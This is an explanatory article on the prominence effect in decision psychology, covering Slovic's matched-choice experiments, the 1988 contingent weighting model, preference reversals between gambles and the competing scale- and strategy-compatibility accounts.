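# The prominence effect: why the most important or most defensible attribute counts for more in choice

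## What is the prominence effect and how is it measured?

People who choose between two jobs often have to trade interesting work against better pay. In the psychology of decision making, the prominence effect is the finding that people give more weight to the attribute they consider more important when they choose between such options than when they state what would make the options equally attractive.

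Suppose that an interesting job pays $60,000 a year, a dull one pays $75,000, and the person deciding thinks that interesting work matters more than pay. An experimenter first asks what the dull job would have to pay to be exactly as attractive as the interesting one, and the person answers $70,000. The dull job pays $5,000 more than that, so by this answer it is the better offer. But when the experimenter asks the person to choose between the jobs, they pick the interesting one. The figures are invented and not everyone behaves like this, but experimenters have found the same tendency in people judging job candidates, medical treatments and baseball players.

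The first experiments examined the old puzzle of how people choose between two options they value equally. In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1974) found that most people chose the option that was better on the more important attribute, rather than choosing at random. A journal version followed in 1975. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of a 1988 paper, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) presented this as a general problem for measuring preferences.

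The prominent attribute, also called primary in the 1988 paper, is the more important attribute in a given decision, and the secondary attribute is the less important one. Researchers define "prominent" slightly differently. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, a later paper, defines it as "most important or salient", while *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) refers to the value that is most important and defensible. A salient attribute may not be important, since a salary in bold print is salient whether or not anyone cares about it. The original experiments used importance to identify the prominent attribute.

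An exchange rate is how much of one attribute a person would give up for one unit of another. In the job example, the answer of $70,000 implies that the extra interest is worth $10,000 a year, while taking the interesting job implies that it is worth at least $15,000.

### Four ways of asking

Psychologists mostly use four tasks to find out what people prefer. Applied to the two jobs, they look like this:

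| Task | What the person does | Answer that implies a preference for the interesting job |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picks one of the two fully described jobs | The interesting job |
| Matching | Fills in the salary that would make the dull job as attractive as the interesting one | Any figure above $75,000 |
| Pricing | States the amount of money that each job offer is worth | A higher amount for the interesting job |
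| Rating | Scores each job on a scale, say from 0 to 100 | A higher score for the interesting job |

The tasks differ in whether they let people express indifference. Someone who is torn can give both jobs the same score, or fill in exactly $75,000. A forced choice doesn't allow this, although an indifferent person could choose at random.

People may also choose without any exchange rate between attributes. In a lexicographic choice, a person decides by the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary does with the letters of words. A lexicographic chooser who puts interesting work first takes the more interesting job whatever the salaries. The prominence effect requires only that the prominent attribute count for more in choice than in matching, so it can occur without lexicographic choice.

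The standard theory of preference rules out such a difference because it assumes procedure invariance, which means that logically equivalent ways of asking should yield the same order of preference. Tversky and colleagues compare this with weighing. One can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on a pan balance or by weighing each separately and comparing the readings, and nobody expects the two methods to give different orders. Slovic's 1995 review of this research, *The Construction of Preference*, distinguishes procedure invariance from description invariance, the requirement that preferences should not depend on how the options are worded. Framing effects, such as people reacting differently to "200 saved" and "400 dead" out of 600, violate description invariance. The prominence effect violates procedure invariance, because preferences can change with the task even when the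 wording of the options stays the same.

A preference reversal occurs when a person prefers one option when asked one way and the other option when asked in an equivalent way. In the best-known reversals, people choose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the second bet. The person with the two job offers also shows a reversal, between matching and choice.

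### Reading a preference from a matching answer

A choice reveals a preference directly. A matching answer is only a number, and it takes a short argument to get from the number to a preference. One of the problems in the 1988 paper concerns two candidates for a job as production engineer, with scores on technical knowledge, the prominent attribute, and on human relations:

| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Human relations |
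|---|---|---|
| X | 86 | 76 |
| Y | 78 | 91 |

In the choice task, people see the whole table and pick a candidate. In the matching task, the experimenter blanks out one number, such as Y's 78, and people fill in the score that would make the two candidates equally suitable. Someone might write 80.

1. The answer means that a candidate with scores of 80 and 91 is exactly as good, in this person's eyes, as X with 86 and 76.
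2. The real Y has 78 and 91. That is the same score on human relations and a lower one on technical knowledge, so the real Y is worse than the candidate with 80 and 91. This step uses dominance, the principle that an option that is better on one attribute and no worse on any other is the better option.
3. X is as good as the candidate with 80, and the candidate with 80 is better than Y. So X is better than Y. This step uses transitivity, the principle that preferences carry over along a chain.

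An answer above 78 therefore implies a preference for X, an answer below 78 implies a preference for Y, and an answer of 78 implies indifference. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) state the general rule that *x* is preferred to *y* exactly when the value filled in for *y* is higher than *y*'s true value.

The same answer also gives an exchange rate. If the person fills in 80, X leads by 6 points on technical knowledge and trails by 15 on human relations. The person judges that these gaps cancel out, so one technical point is worth 15/6, or 2.5, human relations points. The real candidates differ by 8 and 15 points, so the break-even rate is 15/8, or about 1.9. Anyone who values a technical point at more than that should hire X. Someone who fills in 75 has a rate of 15/11, or about 1.4, and should hire Y. Using a single rate assumes that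 every point on a given scale counts the same, but the three-step argument above doesn't need that assumption.

The direction of the inference depends on which cell is blank and on whether more of the attribute is better. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, ask readers to imagine one project that helps 100 Brazilian patients and another, otherwise identical, that helps Argentinians. Someone who says that the second project must help 150 Argentinians to be equally attractive prefers helping Brazilians, because the second project has to help more people to make up the difference. The inference reverses for costs, since lower costs are better. Another problem from 1988 compares a complete clean-up of a polluted beach for $750,000 a year with a partial one for $250,000. Someone who says that the partial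 clean-up would have to cost $100,000 to be as good a deal must prefer the complete one, because the partial one actually costs more than that.

Some answers make no sense as matches. If someone writes 90 for Y's technical knowledge, Y is better than X on both attributes, so the two can't be equally good. Experimenters have to decide how to handle participants who give such answers.

### Separate groups, or the same people twice

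One of the two main tests for the effect uses separate groups. One group chooses between X, which is better on the prominent attribute, and Y. The other group sees the same problem with one value missing and fills in the value that would make the options equally attractive. From each of these matching answers, researchers work out which option the person should prefer. They count the result as a prominence effect if the share of people who choose X is clearly larger than the share whose matching answers favour X. Because each person does only one task, nobody can try to be consistent with an earlier answer. However, the design can show a reversal only between groups, not within one person's answers.

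Noise in people's answers complicates that comparison. Suppose everyone slightly prefers Y, but people answer more carelessly when choosing than when matching, so 85% of the matching answers favour Y but only 60% of people choose it. X then gets 40% of the choices but only 15% of the matching answers. This gap looks like a prominence effect, even though each person's exchange rate between the attributes is the same in both tasks.

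In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) calculate how far choices and valuations, which include matching and pricing, can differ through error alone when preferences are stable. If they assume only that each person's errors are symmetric, the share of people who choose X and the share whose valuations favour X can differ by as much as 50 percentage points. Under their strictest assumptions, both shares must fall on the same side of one half. A result in which most people choose X but most matching answers favour Y is therefore much stronger evidence than a gap of the same size with both shares on the same side of one half.

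Their data concern lotteries, not prominence, so they do not show that the prominence effect is an artefact, but they do show how weak a comparison of shares can be. Under the strictest assumptions, they could rule out stable preferences in only 20% of 323 earlier experiments on choice and valuation. When they had choices and valuations from the same people, and added assumptions about the shape of the noise, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 datasets, with no consistent direction overall. They recommend asking the same people for both choices and valuations.

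Slovic's original design asks the same people twice, using their answers from the matching task as options in the choice task. In his first experiment, 41 students at the University of Michigan filled in a missing number so that two baseball players would be equally valuable to their teams. The players differed in home runs and in batting average, which is roughly how often a batter gets a hit. Slovic left out a different one of the four numbers for each of four groups, so that a quirk in how people fill in one of them could not easily produce the result. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, the students ranked four players, including the two they had made equal. Slovic placed other judgment tasks around the critical ones to make it harder for students to recognise the pairs or recall their earlier answers.

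The benchmark in this match-then-choose design is an even split, because most theories of choice at the time implied that people who value two options equally will pick each about half the time. A clear majority for the option that is better on the prominent attribute departs from this benchmark.

Researchers need to know beforehand which attribute is prominent, or the test becomes circular. In a pilot study, Slovic asked 14 people whether batting average matters more than home runs, and 12 said it does. In his second experiment, each participant divided 100 points between the two attributes according to their importance. Erlandsson and colleagues instead named eight attributes they suspected were prominent, such as the age of patients, and then used choices between matched projects to determine which of them were. This is a reasonable way to discover prominent attributes, but it cannot also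 test whether attributes that people independently call important weigh more in choice.

Another problem with exactly equal options is that either choice agrees with a truly indifferent person's preferences, so they may simply use the more important attribute to break the tie. Slovic himself raised the possibility that people might look for an easily justified reason only when nothing else settles the choice. An uneven split between matched options shows that choices follow a pattern, but not how much extra weight the prominent attribute gets. Persson and colleagues, who used the design in Sweden and with international experts on health-care priorities, concede that they could not measure how far people had moved from their stated indifference points. They suggest asking how much more the favoured option would have to cost before the person switched. Tie-breaking is less of a problem in the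 separate-groups design, because the experimenter fixes the options in advance and few people will find them exactly equal.

The Swedish study also shows that matching can produce many unusable answers. Participants saw two treatments, one safer than the other, and filled in the cost at which the safer one would be equally attractive. A usable answer had to exceed the cost of the riskier treatment. Of 1,217 participants, 660 gave a usable answer in a scenario about cancer and 844 in one about slipped discs. Persson and colleagues think that most of the others were protesting against putting a price on health. The resulting percentages describe only people who were willing and able to make the trade, a little over half the sample in the cancer scenario.

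### What counts as an anomaly

Caring more about lives than about money is not an error, even at a very high exchange rate. In the cancer scenario, the riskier treatment costs 1 million Swedish kronor per patient and kills 1% of patients during treatment, while the safer one kills nobody. Suppose a participant fills in 3 million kronor as the cost of the safer treatment. They are then willing to spend an extra 2 million per patient to remove a 1% risk of death, or 200 million per death avoided. That figure may seem too high or too low, but it is not inconsistent. If the safer treatment turns out to cost 5 million, choosing the riskier one is consistent with the same exchange rate, because avoiding a death would now cost 400 million.

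The anomaly arises if they choose the safer treatment at 5 million. That choice implies that avoiding a death is worth at least 400 million kronor, twice what they had stated, although the patients, the risks and the purpose of the money are the same. They can't explain the difference by saying that safety comes before any amount of money, because then they could not have given 3 million, or any other figure, as the point at which the two treatments were equally good.

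## What did the original experiments find?

The baseball study was one of four experiments in Slovic's 1974 report. In all four, people chose between options that they had judged equal in value or that he had told them to treat as equal.

### Choices between matched options

Of the 41 Michigan students, 22 ranked the player with the higher batting average above the home-run hitter both times, 6 ranked the home-run hitter higher both times, and 13 switched. If they had tossed a coin each time, about 10 would have favoured the higher batting average twice, about 10 would have favoured the home-run hitter twice, and the other half would have switched. The students had also matched two teams, one with more wins against the first-place team and one with more wins against the last-place team. Slovic took the record against the first-place team to be the prominent attribute. On this pair, 26 students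 favoured the team with the better record against the first-place team both times, 5 favoured the other team both times, and 10 switched.

The second experiment was larger and covered more kinds of decision. Slovic paid 101 students at the University of Oregon to match ten pairs of options. In one pair, the first option was a gift package with $10 in cash and a coupon book worth $32, and the second was a package with $20 in cash and a coupon book worth $18. As before, each student saw the pair with one of the four numbers missing and filled it in. The students then rated some jobs, as a distraction, and chose between the options they had just matched. A week later they divided 100 points between the two attributes of each pair according to importance, and chose again.

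| Pair | Attributes | Average points for the more important attribute | First choices favouring that attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift packages | Cash; value of coupon book | 73 | 88% |
| Baseball teams | Wins against first-place team; wins against last-place team | 71 | 85% |
| College applicants | English; motivation to achieve | 61 | 81% |
| Secretarial applicants | Typing speed; typing accuracy | 60 | 79% |
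| Routes to work | Distance; travel time | 68 | 79% |
| Car tyres | Cost; tread life | 58 | 79% |
| Baseball players | Home runs; batting average | 63 | 77% |
| Readers | Speed; comprehension | 65 | 77% |
| Television commercials | Number per hour; minutes per hour | 68 | 68% |
| Athletes | Chin-ups; sit-ups | 58 | 64% |

The average in the last column is 78%, compared with 76% in the 1975 journal version. The choices a week later were almost the same overall, and 80% of individual answers did not change. People therefore chose in a fairly stable way between options they themselves had judged equal in value.

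The tendency was usually stronger when one attribute mattered much more than the other. Across the ten pairs, the rank correlation between the importance points and the share of choices was 0.52. Tyres and television commercials did not fit this pattern well. The students considered the cost and tread life of tyres almost equally important, yet 79% chose by whichever they had rated higher.

The points also allow a rough test of how people were choosing. Suppose each student settled each choice by a single attribute, picked at random in proportion to its points, so that an attribute with 73 points decided 73% of the choices. Over the ten pairs, about 65% of choices would then favour the more important attribute, well below the 78% that Slovic found. The observed percentage was higher than the more important attribute's points in every pair except television commercials, where the two were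 equal. If everyone had chosen lexicographically, all the choices would have favoured the more important attribute.

The 78% figure is slightly weaker evidence because the students rated the importance of the attributes a week after their first choices. Some of them may have given more points to an attribute because they had already chosen by it. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, because a separate pilot group said that batting average matters more than home runs.

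### Faulty matches and ties

Slovic saw that the results could also mislead if people gave the prominent attribute too little weight while matching. The option that was better on that attribute would then be the better option overall, and people would be right to choose it. He therefore ran a third experiment with a more careful way of finding equally valued options, and a fourth with no matching at all.

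The third experiment used bundles of cigarettes and money, and its participants were 14 male students who smoked and had taken college mathematics. Critics had complained that filling in a blank is difficult and gives people no reason to think hard, so Slovic used a method that MacCrimmon and Toda had developed in 1969. Each student practised on bundles of money and ballpoint pens, then drew four curves on graph paper. Each curve joined all the bundles he valued as much as a reference bundle, such as nine packs of cigarettes and no money. He would take the bundles above the curve instead of the reference bundle and refuse those below it.

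The students had a reason to draw their curves carefully, because part of their pay depended on a bundle picked at random. If it lay in the region that a student had marked as acceptable, he received it, and otherwise he received the reference bundle. Slovic then took four points from each curve and paired each with every other, which gave six pairs per curve and 24 per student. Two or three days later, the students chose between the bundles in each of these pairs, mixed with 24 other pairs. They knew that they would receive the bundle they chose in one of the pairs.

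Slovic excluded five students because their curves did not capture indifference. The curves depended heavily on what the reference bundle contained, and the students seemed to overvalue whatever was in it. Of the remaining nine, five clearly favoured the bundles with more money, choosing them between 75% and 96% of the time. A sixth preferred one particular bundle on each curve and otherwise always chose the one with more money. The seventh usually chose more cigarettes, and the last two showed no clear preference, though one of them said afterwards that he had been choosing at random.

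Together, the nine students picked the bundle with more money in 141 of 204 choices, or 69%. That is close to the earlier results, but it comes from very few people. Slovic also assumed that money was the prominent attribute without asking the students, and it may not have been for the one who kept taking cigarettes.

In the fourth experiment, 11 staff members at the Oregon Research Institute, who were typists or depended on typists for their work, imagined hiring one of two typists. Typist A was faster and Typist B produced better-looking work. Slovic gave no figures, but told the participants that, in their own view, A's advantage in speed exactly offset B's advantage in quality. Ten of the 11 chose B. One explained, "I would rather be neat than speedy", but that preference doesn't break the tie because the tie already took it into account.

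Some of the explanations suggested that people were implicitly denying the tie, so Slovic interviewed six more employees and had the experimenter correct them whenever they did this. One refused to choose and proposed tossing a coin. The other five chose B. In one interview, the participant first questioned whether A was so much faster, then credited B with higher intelligence and more imagination. The experimenter objected that this only widened B's advantage and asked the participant to treat the two as equal even with those qualities included. The participant still chose B, and agreed that B would be the more comfortable choice to live with.

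Nobody had to match the options, so a faulty match cannot explain the choice of B. But the experiment depends entirely on people accepting someone else's claim that the options are equal, and the interviews show that they were reluctant to do so. This experiment is also the most open to the tie-breaking objection, since the options are equal by definition.

The tie-breaking view adds little to the standard theory of preference. People have stable exchange rates between attributes, choose the better option whenever there is one, and use the prominent attribute when the options are equally good. If so, the results would give no reason to expect someone to choose an option that is clearly worse by their own exchange rate, and they would matter little outside the laboratory, where exact ties are presumably rare.

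Slovic suspected that the need for an easily justified choice also mattered when options were not nearly tied, but said his data did not show it. For support he pointed to "Zero Defects", a programme that more than 12,000 firms had adopted to stop their employees making mistakes. Once firms made quality the primary goal, their productivity fell, they missed production deadlines and they spoiled more goods, and many of them dropped the programme. The case fits his suspicion, but nobody had asked the managers beforehand how much output they would give up for better quality. His own prediction was limited to near-ties. He thought that a government that had long hesitated between one alliance that was better for trade and another that was better for defence, and that regarded defence as more important, would choose the latter alliance with a probability of 0.7 or 0.8.

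### Separate groups in 1988

Slovic recalls in his 1995 review that, about a decade later, Amos Tversky saw these results as the beginnings of a general theory of why people's answers depend on how they are asked. Tversky and his colleagues switched to the separate-groups design for the experiments they published in 1988.

This answers most of the tie-breaking objection, because a rule for ties can affect only the few people who are indifferent between the options. Such a rule cannot explain a result in which most people in one group choose an option that most people in the other group judge to be worse.

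The 1988 paper reports six problems of this kind, among them the two production engineers and the polluted beach. On average, 62% of people chose the option that was better on the prominent attribute, but only 24% of matching answers favoured it. The most striking result comes from a problem about traffic accidents, though the effect doesn't depend on it:

| Problem | Choices favouring the prominent attribute | Matching answers favouring the prominent attribute |
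|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 68% | 4% |
| Average of the other five problems | About 61% | About 28% |
| Average of all six problems | 62% | 24% |

In the traffic problem, people compare two road safety programmes. 500 deaths would still occur under Programme X, which would cost $55 million, and 570 under Programme Y, which would cost $12 million. Tversky and colleagues treated the number of deaths as the prominent attribute and cost as the secondary one.

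X costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more deaths, which is about $614,000 for each additional death prevented. People should prefer X if they would pay more than that to prevent a death, and Y if they would pay less.

In the choice group, 68% picked X, so 68% acted as if preventing a death were worth at least $614,000. Their choices put no upper limit on the amount. Someone who would pay $700,000 picks X, and so does someone who would pay $10 million or who ignores cost altogether. (The 1988 paper gives 67% where it presents the problem and 68% in its table of results, and the figure in Slovic's review is 67%.)

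The matching groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing. Suppose, to take an invented case, that someone thinks it is worth $200,000 to prevent a death. For this person, 70 deaths are worth $14 million, and $43 million is worth 215 deaths. If they apply that rate consistently, their answer depends on the missing number as follows:

| Missing number | Actual figure | Answer at $200,000 per death | Answers that would favour X |
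|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of X | $55 million | $26 million | Above $55 million |
| Cost of Y | $12 million | $41 million | Below $12 million |
| Deaths under X | 500 | 355 | Above 500 |
| Deaths under Y | 570 | 715 | Below 570 |

All four answers imply a preference for Y. In the first row, for example, X would have to cost $26 million to be as attractive as Y, but it costs more than twice that.

Leaving out different numbers also protects against a bias that some people may have towards filling in a figure too close to the one they can see for the other programme. This bias makes Y look better than it should if the missing number is a cost, but makes X look better if it is a number of deaths.

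Only 4% of the matching answers favoured X. The other 96% implied that preventing a death was worth no more than $614,000, and nearly all of them favoured Y outright. If the groups held the same values, at least 64% of people would choose a programme they would not favour in the matching task.

Random error is unlikely to explain the 64-point gap, which exceeds the 50-point limit that O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated for symmetric errors. The averages over all six problems are weaker evidence against random error. They fall on opposite sides of 50% but are only 38 points apart, which would be within the limit for a single problem.

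The choice and matching groups also differ in more than one way, because only the choice group sees all four numbers and only the matching groups have to produce one. Seeing both full descriptions may draw attention to the 70 extra deaths, or people may find it hard to come up with a figure.

Tversky and colleagues therefore tried an intermediate procedure. People saw the complete problem, as in the choice task, and judged whether $55 million was too high or too low a cost for X to be as attractive as Y. "Too high" implies a preference for Y, and "too low" a preference for X. The task still asks for one of two answers, as a choice does, but it also makes people think about the cost at which the programmes would be equally attractive, as matching does.

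The intermediate procedure gave results between those for choice and matching. If the gap between choice and matching came only from the missing number and the effort of producing a figure, this procedure should have given the same result as choice. It didn't, so thinking about the point of equality seems to make some people give cost more weight. But the results didn't drop to the level of matching, so having to produce an exact number, or not seeing the original one, probably contributes to the gap as well.

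### The contingent weighting model

The 1988 paper also contains a mathematical model of the effect. Tversky and colleagues call it contingent weighting because the weight of each attribute depends on the task. The model has several versions, each stricter than the one before. In the model, *p* is an option's score on the prominent attribute and *s* is its score on the secondary attribute. When less is better, as with deaths and costs, a lower number counts as a higher score.

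The general version is

value = *U*(*F*(*p*), *G*(*s*))

Here *F* and *G* turn the two scores into subjective amounts, and *U* combines these into an overall value. With *F*, for example, ten more points on technical knowledge can matter a lot for a weak engineer and very little for a brilliant one. *F* and *G* stay the same in choice and matching, and only *U* can change with the task.

This allows the exchange rate in choice to be twice the matching rate for one pair of candidates and ten times the matching rate for another. The proportional version requires the exchange rate in choice to be the same multiple of the matching rate everywhere on the two scales. If a technical point is worth twice as much in choice as in matching when the candidates are weak, it must also be worth twice as much when they are strong.

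In the additive version, people weight the two subjective amounts and add them up:

value = *a* · *F*(*p*) + *b* · *G*(*s*)

The weights *a* and *b* may differ between choice and matching, but everything else stays the same. This requires what the paper calls an interlocking condition. Roughly, people must rank the sizes of differences within a single attribute the same way in both tasks. Suppose people's choices show that going from 60 to 70 on technical knowledge makes up for a bigger loss in human relations than going from 80 to 90 does. Their matching answers must then put these two improvements in the same order, though the amount of human relations each is worth may differ. Without such a condition, one could not tell a change in the weight of an attribute from a change in how people perceive its scale.

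The linear version is the simplest. It drops *F* and *G* and uses the scores as they stand:

value = *a* · *p* + *b* · *s*

Now every death prevented counts as much as any other, and every dollar counts as much as any other dollar. The exchange rate is *a*/*b* units of the secondary attribute per unit of the prominent one.

The size of the prominence effect is then a single number, θ (theta). It is the relative weight of the secondary attribute in choice divided by its relative weight in matching:

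θ = (*b*/*a* in choice) ÷ (*b*/*a* in matching)

If θ is 1, people use the same exchange rate in both tasks and there is no prominence effect. If θ is 0.5, the secondary attribute has half as much relative weight in choice as in matching, so the exchange rate doubles. As θ approaches 0, the secondary attribute stops counting in choice, and people choose almost lexicographically.

The traffic problem shows how to get such a number from two groups that did different tasks. Suppose both groups have the same spread of matching exchange rates and θ is the same for everyone. A person who values preventing a death at *r* dollars when matching will then value it at *r*/θ dollars when choosing. This person picks X if *r*/θ is more than $614,000, which means *r* is more than θ × $614,000.

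1. In the choice group, 68% picked X. So θ × $614,000 must be the amount that 68% of the matching answers exceed.
2. Suppose that this amount turns out to be $117,000 per death.
3. Then θ = 117,000/614,000, or about 0.19.

The $117,000 figure is an illustration, chosen to give the lowest of the six values of θ in the 1988 paper, which range from 0.19 to 0.86. At 0.19, the secondary attribute has about a fifth of the relative weight in choice that it has in matching. Someone whose matching answer implies they would pay $117,000 to prevent a death will choose as if they would pay $614,000.

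The same figures show who would reverse their preference. When the cost of X is missing, someone who uses a value of $117,000 per death answers about $20 million, which is the $12 million that Y costs plus $8 million for the 70 deaths. Everyone who answers between $20 million and $55 million prefers Y in matching but would pick X in a choice. Since 68% of people answer above $20 million and 4% answer above $55 million, this group is 64% of the total.

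At the other end of the range, the effect is easy to miss. For the two production engineers, the break-even rate was 15/8, or 1.875, human relations points per technical point. With θ at 0.86, a person would choose X if their matching rate was above about 1.6, which means filling in a missing technical score above about 76.7 for candidate Y. An answer above 78 already implies a preference for X. Among people who answer in whole numbers, only those who fill in 77 would switch from Y to X, and those who fill in 78 would go from indifference to choosing X. If θ were 0.19 in this problem, everyone who filled in a score between 44 and 77 would switch.

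A range from 0.19 to 0.86 is too wide for θ to be a constant of human decision making. The model describes how large the effect was in a particular problem, but it doesn't predict how large it will be in the next one. Fitting a single problem isn't evidence for the model either, because there is only one share of choices to explain and some value of θ can usually reproduce it.

A different account fits the traffic results just as well. Suppose that two-thirds of people look only at the number of deaths when they choose, while the rest stick to the exchange rate in their matching answer. Two-thirds of the 96% whose matching answers do not favour X would then choose X, which is 64% of all participants. Adding the 4% who favour X in both tasks gives 68%, the share in the experiment. On this account, most people ignore cost when they choose and the rest give it its usual weight, so nobody gives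 it a fifth of that weight.

Raising the price of X would help tell these accounts apart. If X cost $200 million instead of $55 million, each additional death prevented would cost about $2.7 million. With θ at 0.19, only people whose matching answers put the value above roughly $510,000 would still pick X. Probably few would, since only 4% of the matching answers were above $614,000. But people who look only at deaths would keep choosing X at any price, and its share would stay at about two-thirds or more.

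Tversky and colleagues also meant the model to cover preference reversals between gambles, but Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that it did not fit people's ratings and buying prices for gambles. They could describe their results with a theory in which the way people are asked changes the process of judgment itself.

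## Does the effect appear in prices and ratings?

Tversky and colleagues applied their model to gambles because they regarded pricing as a kind of matching. Someone who says a bet is worth $5 is naming the amount of cash they would find as attractive as the bet. If the chance of winning is the prominent attribute, it should count for more when people choose between bets than when they price them. The chance of winning does count for more in choice, but prominence is probably not the main reason.

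### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

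In their first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and stated the lowest price they would sell it for. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. Of the students, 127 (73%) did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

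Students chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, but did the opposite in only 3%. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random errors alone would have made the two equally common, so carelessness can't explain the difference. The students weren't torn between the bets either. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and when they chose the safer bet, the average was about 3.1 whether or not they later contradicted themselves.

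The mistake seems to lie in the price of the long shot. On average, students asked for 7 cents less than the average return on the safer bets, but $3.56 more than the average return on the long shots. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. The adjustment needed is tiny for a 99% chance of $4 but large for a 33% chance of $16. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

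He was one of 14 students who played for real money in a later experiment. Eleven of them reversed at least once, and the experimenter then tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and two stood by their answers. The other three gave in only when the experimenter showed how someone could exploit them by selling them the long shot at the price they had set, letting them swap it for the safer bet they preferred, buying that bet back at the lower price they had put on it, and starting again.

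Slovic recounts economists' attempts to eliminate the reversals. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible objections, including weak incentives and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in experimental markets, where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. But Collins and James (2015) point out that reversals can become rarer because a pricing procedure produces prices that better match people's choices, without anyone becoming fundamentally more rational.

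### Filling in the odds or the prize

Another explanation for these reversals is scale compatibility, the idea that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. When people price a bet, the price and the prize are both in dollars, but the chance of winning is not. They may therefore give the prize too much weight, whatever they consider most important about the bet.

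In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) separated the two explanations by having people fill in the missing chance of winning in one version of the matching task and the missing prize in the other.

| Task | Answers favouring the safer bet |
|---|---|
| Choice | 76% |
| Matching, chance of winning missing | 73% |
| Matching, prize missing | 49% |

Prominence can't explain the 24-point gap between the two matching tasks, because the chance of winning is equally important in both. Scale compatibility predicts the gap. People who fill in a prize give more weight to prizes, which helps the long shot, and people who fill in a probability give more weight to probabilities, which helps the safer bet.

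Prominence could still play a part, even though the figures for choice (76%) and for filling in the chance of winning (73%) are similar. Scale compatibility favours the safer bet in that version of matching, so it could hide the drop that prominence predicts. If it distorts both versions of matching equally, in opposite directions, a matching task without this distortion would give about 61%, the average of 73% and 49%. The remaining 15-point difference from choice could then be a prominence effect. The two distortions may not be equal, but the calculation shows how both biases could affect these data.

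Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced the money prizes in some bets with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two. These prizes aren't measured in dollars, as prices are, so scale compatibility predicts fewer preference reversals. The rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This supports scale compatibility as a major cause, but something else must produce the remaining reversals.

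*The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) tested where the inconsistency arises by also offering people a choice between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. They also choose between each bet and $5. If they take the $5 over the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot relative to their own choices. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. Only 10% came from circular preferences, such as choosing the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet.

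The same researchers showed that the reversals don't depend on risk. Their participants chose between delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in 5 years, and also stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept for each. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on the later one 75% of the time. In more than half of cases, the same person did both.

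Waiting another three and a half years for the $2,500 is equivalent to earning about 13.6% a year on the $1,600. People who took the earlier payment acted as if they required a higher return than that, but most of them set prices that implied they would accept a lower one. Scale compatibility explains this because both the payments and the prices are in dollars, while the delay is in years. But if people regard the delay as the prominent attribute, prominence predicts the same reversal. The experiment shows that the reversal can occur without risk, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

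### Ratings and strength of preference

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared five tasks for options that involved no risk and differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. Applied to the interesting job at $60,000 and the dull one at $75,000, with interest as the prominent attribute, the tasks and results look like this:

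| Task | Question about the jobs | How often people favoured the option better on the prominent attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which job would you take? | More often |
| Strength of preference | Which job do you prefer, and how strongly? | More often |
| Rating | How good is each job on a scale? | In between |
| Matching | What salary would make the jobs equally attractive? | Less often |
| Money equivalent | How much money is each job offer worth? | Less often |

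When people said how strongly they preferred one option, they could answer that they preferred it only slightly. They still favoured the prominent attribute more than in matching, so the effect doesn't depend on forcing an all-or-nothing answer. The results for ratings suggest that producing a number isn't enough to remove the effect either. A person can give a job 80 out of 100 on a general impression, without working out how much salary would make up for boredom.

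Fischer and Hawkins concluded that the prominence effect was much stronger than scale compatibility in these riskless decisions. They explained the effect by strategy compatibility, the idea that people tend to reason qualitatively in qualitative tasks and quantitatively in quantitative ones. Their conclusion is consistent with the evidence from gambles. Prizes and prices are both amounts of money, so starting with the prize is an easy way to price a bet, but someone pricing an interesting job has no equally obvious figure to start from.

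Ratings can also differ from choices for other reasons. In *Attribute–Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals*, Nowlis and Simonson (1997) propose that attributes that are easy to compare, such as price, count for more when people compare brands directly. They propose that attributes that are harder to compare but mean more on their own, such as brand name, count for more when people rate how likely they are to buy each brand. A shopper who cares most about the brand could therefore give it less weight in choice than in ratings, which is the opposite of the prominence effect.

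### Clean air, computers and chocolate

Economists often value public goods by asking people what they would pay for them, a method called contingent valuation. Irwin, Slovic, Lichtenstein and McClelland (1993) compared this method with choice by asking people to choose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and to state how much money each improvement was worth to them. In Slovic's summary of the experiment, 41% chose the better air quality but put a higher price on the computer.

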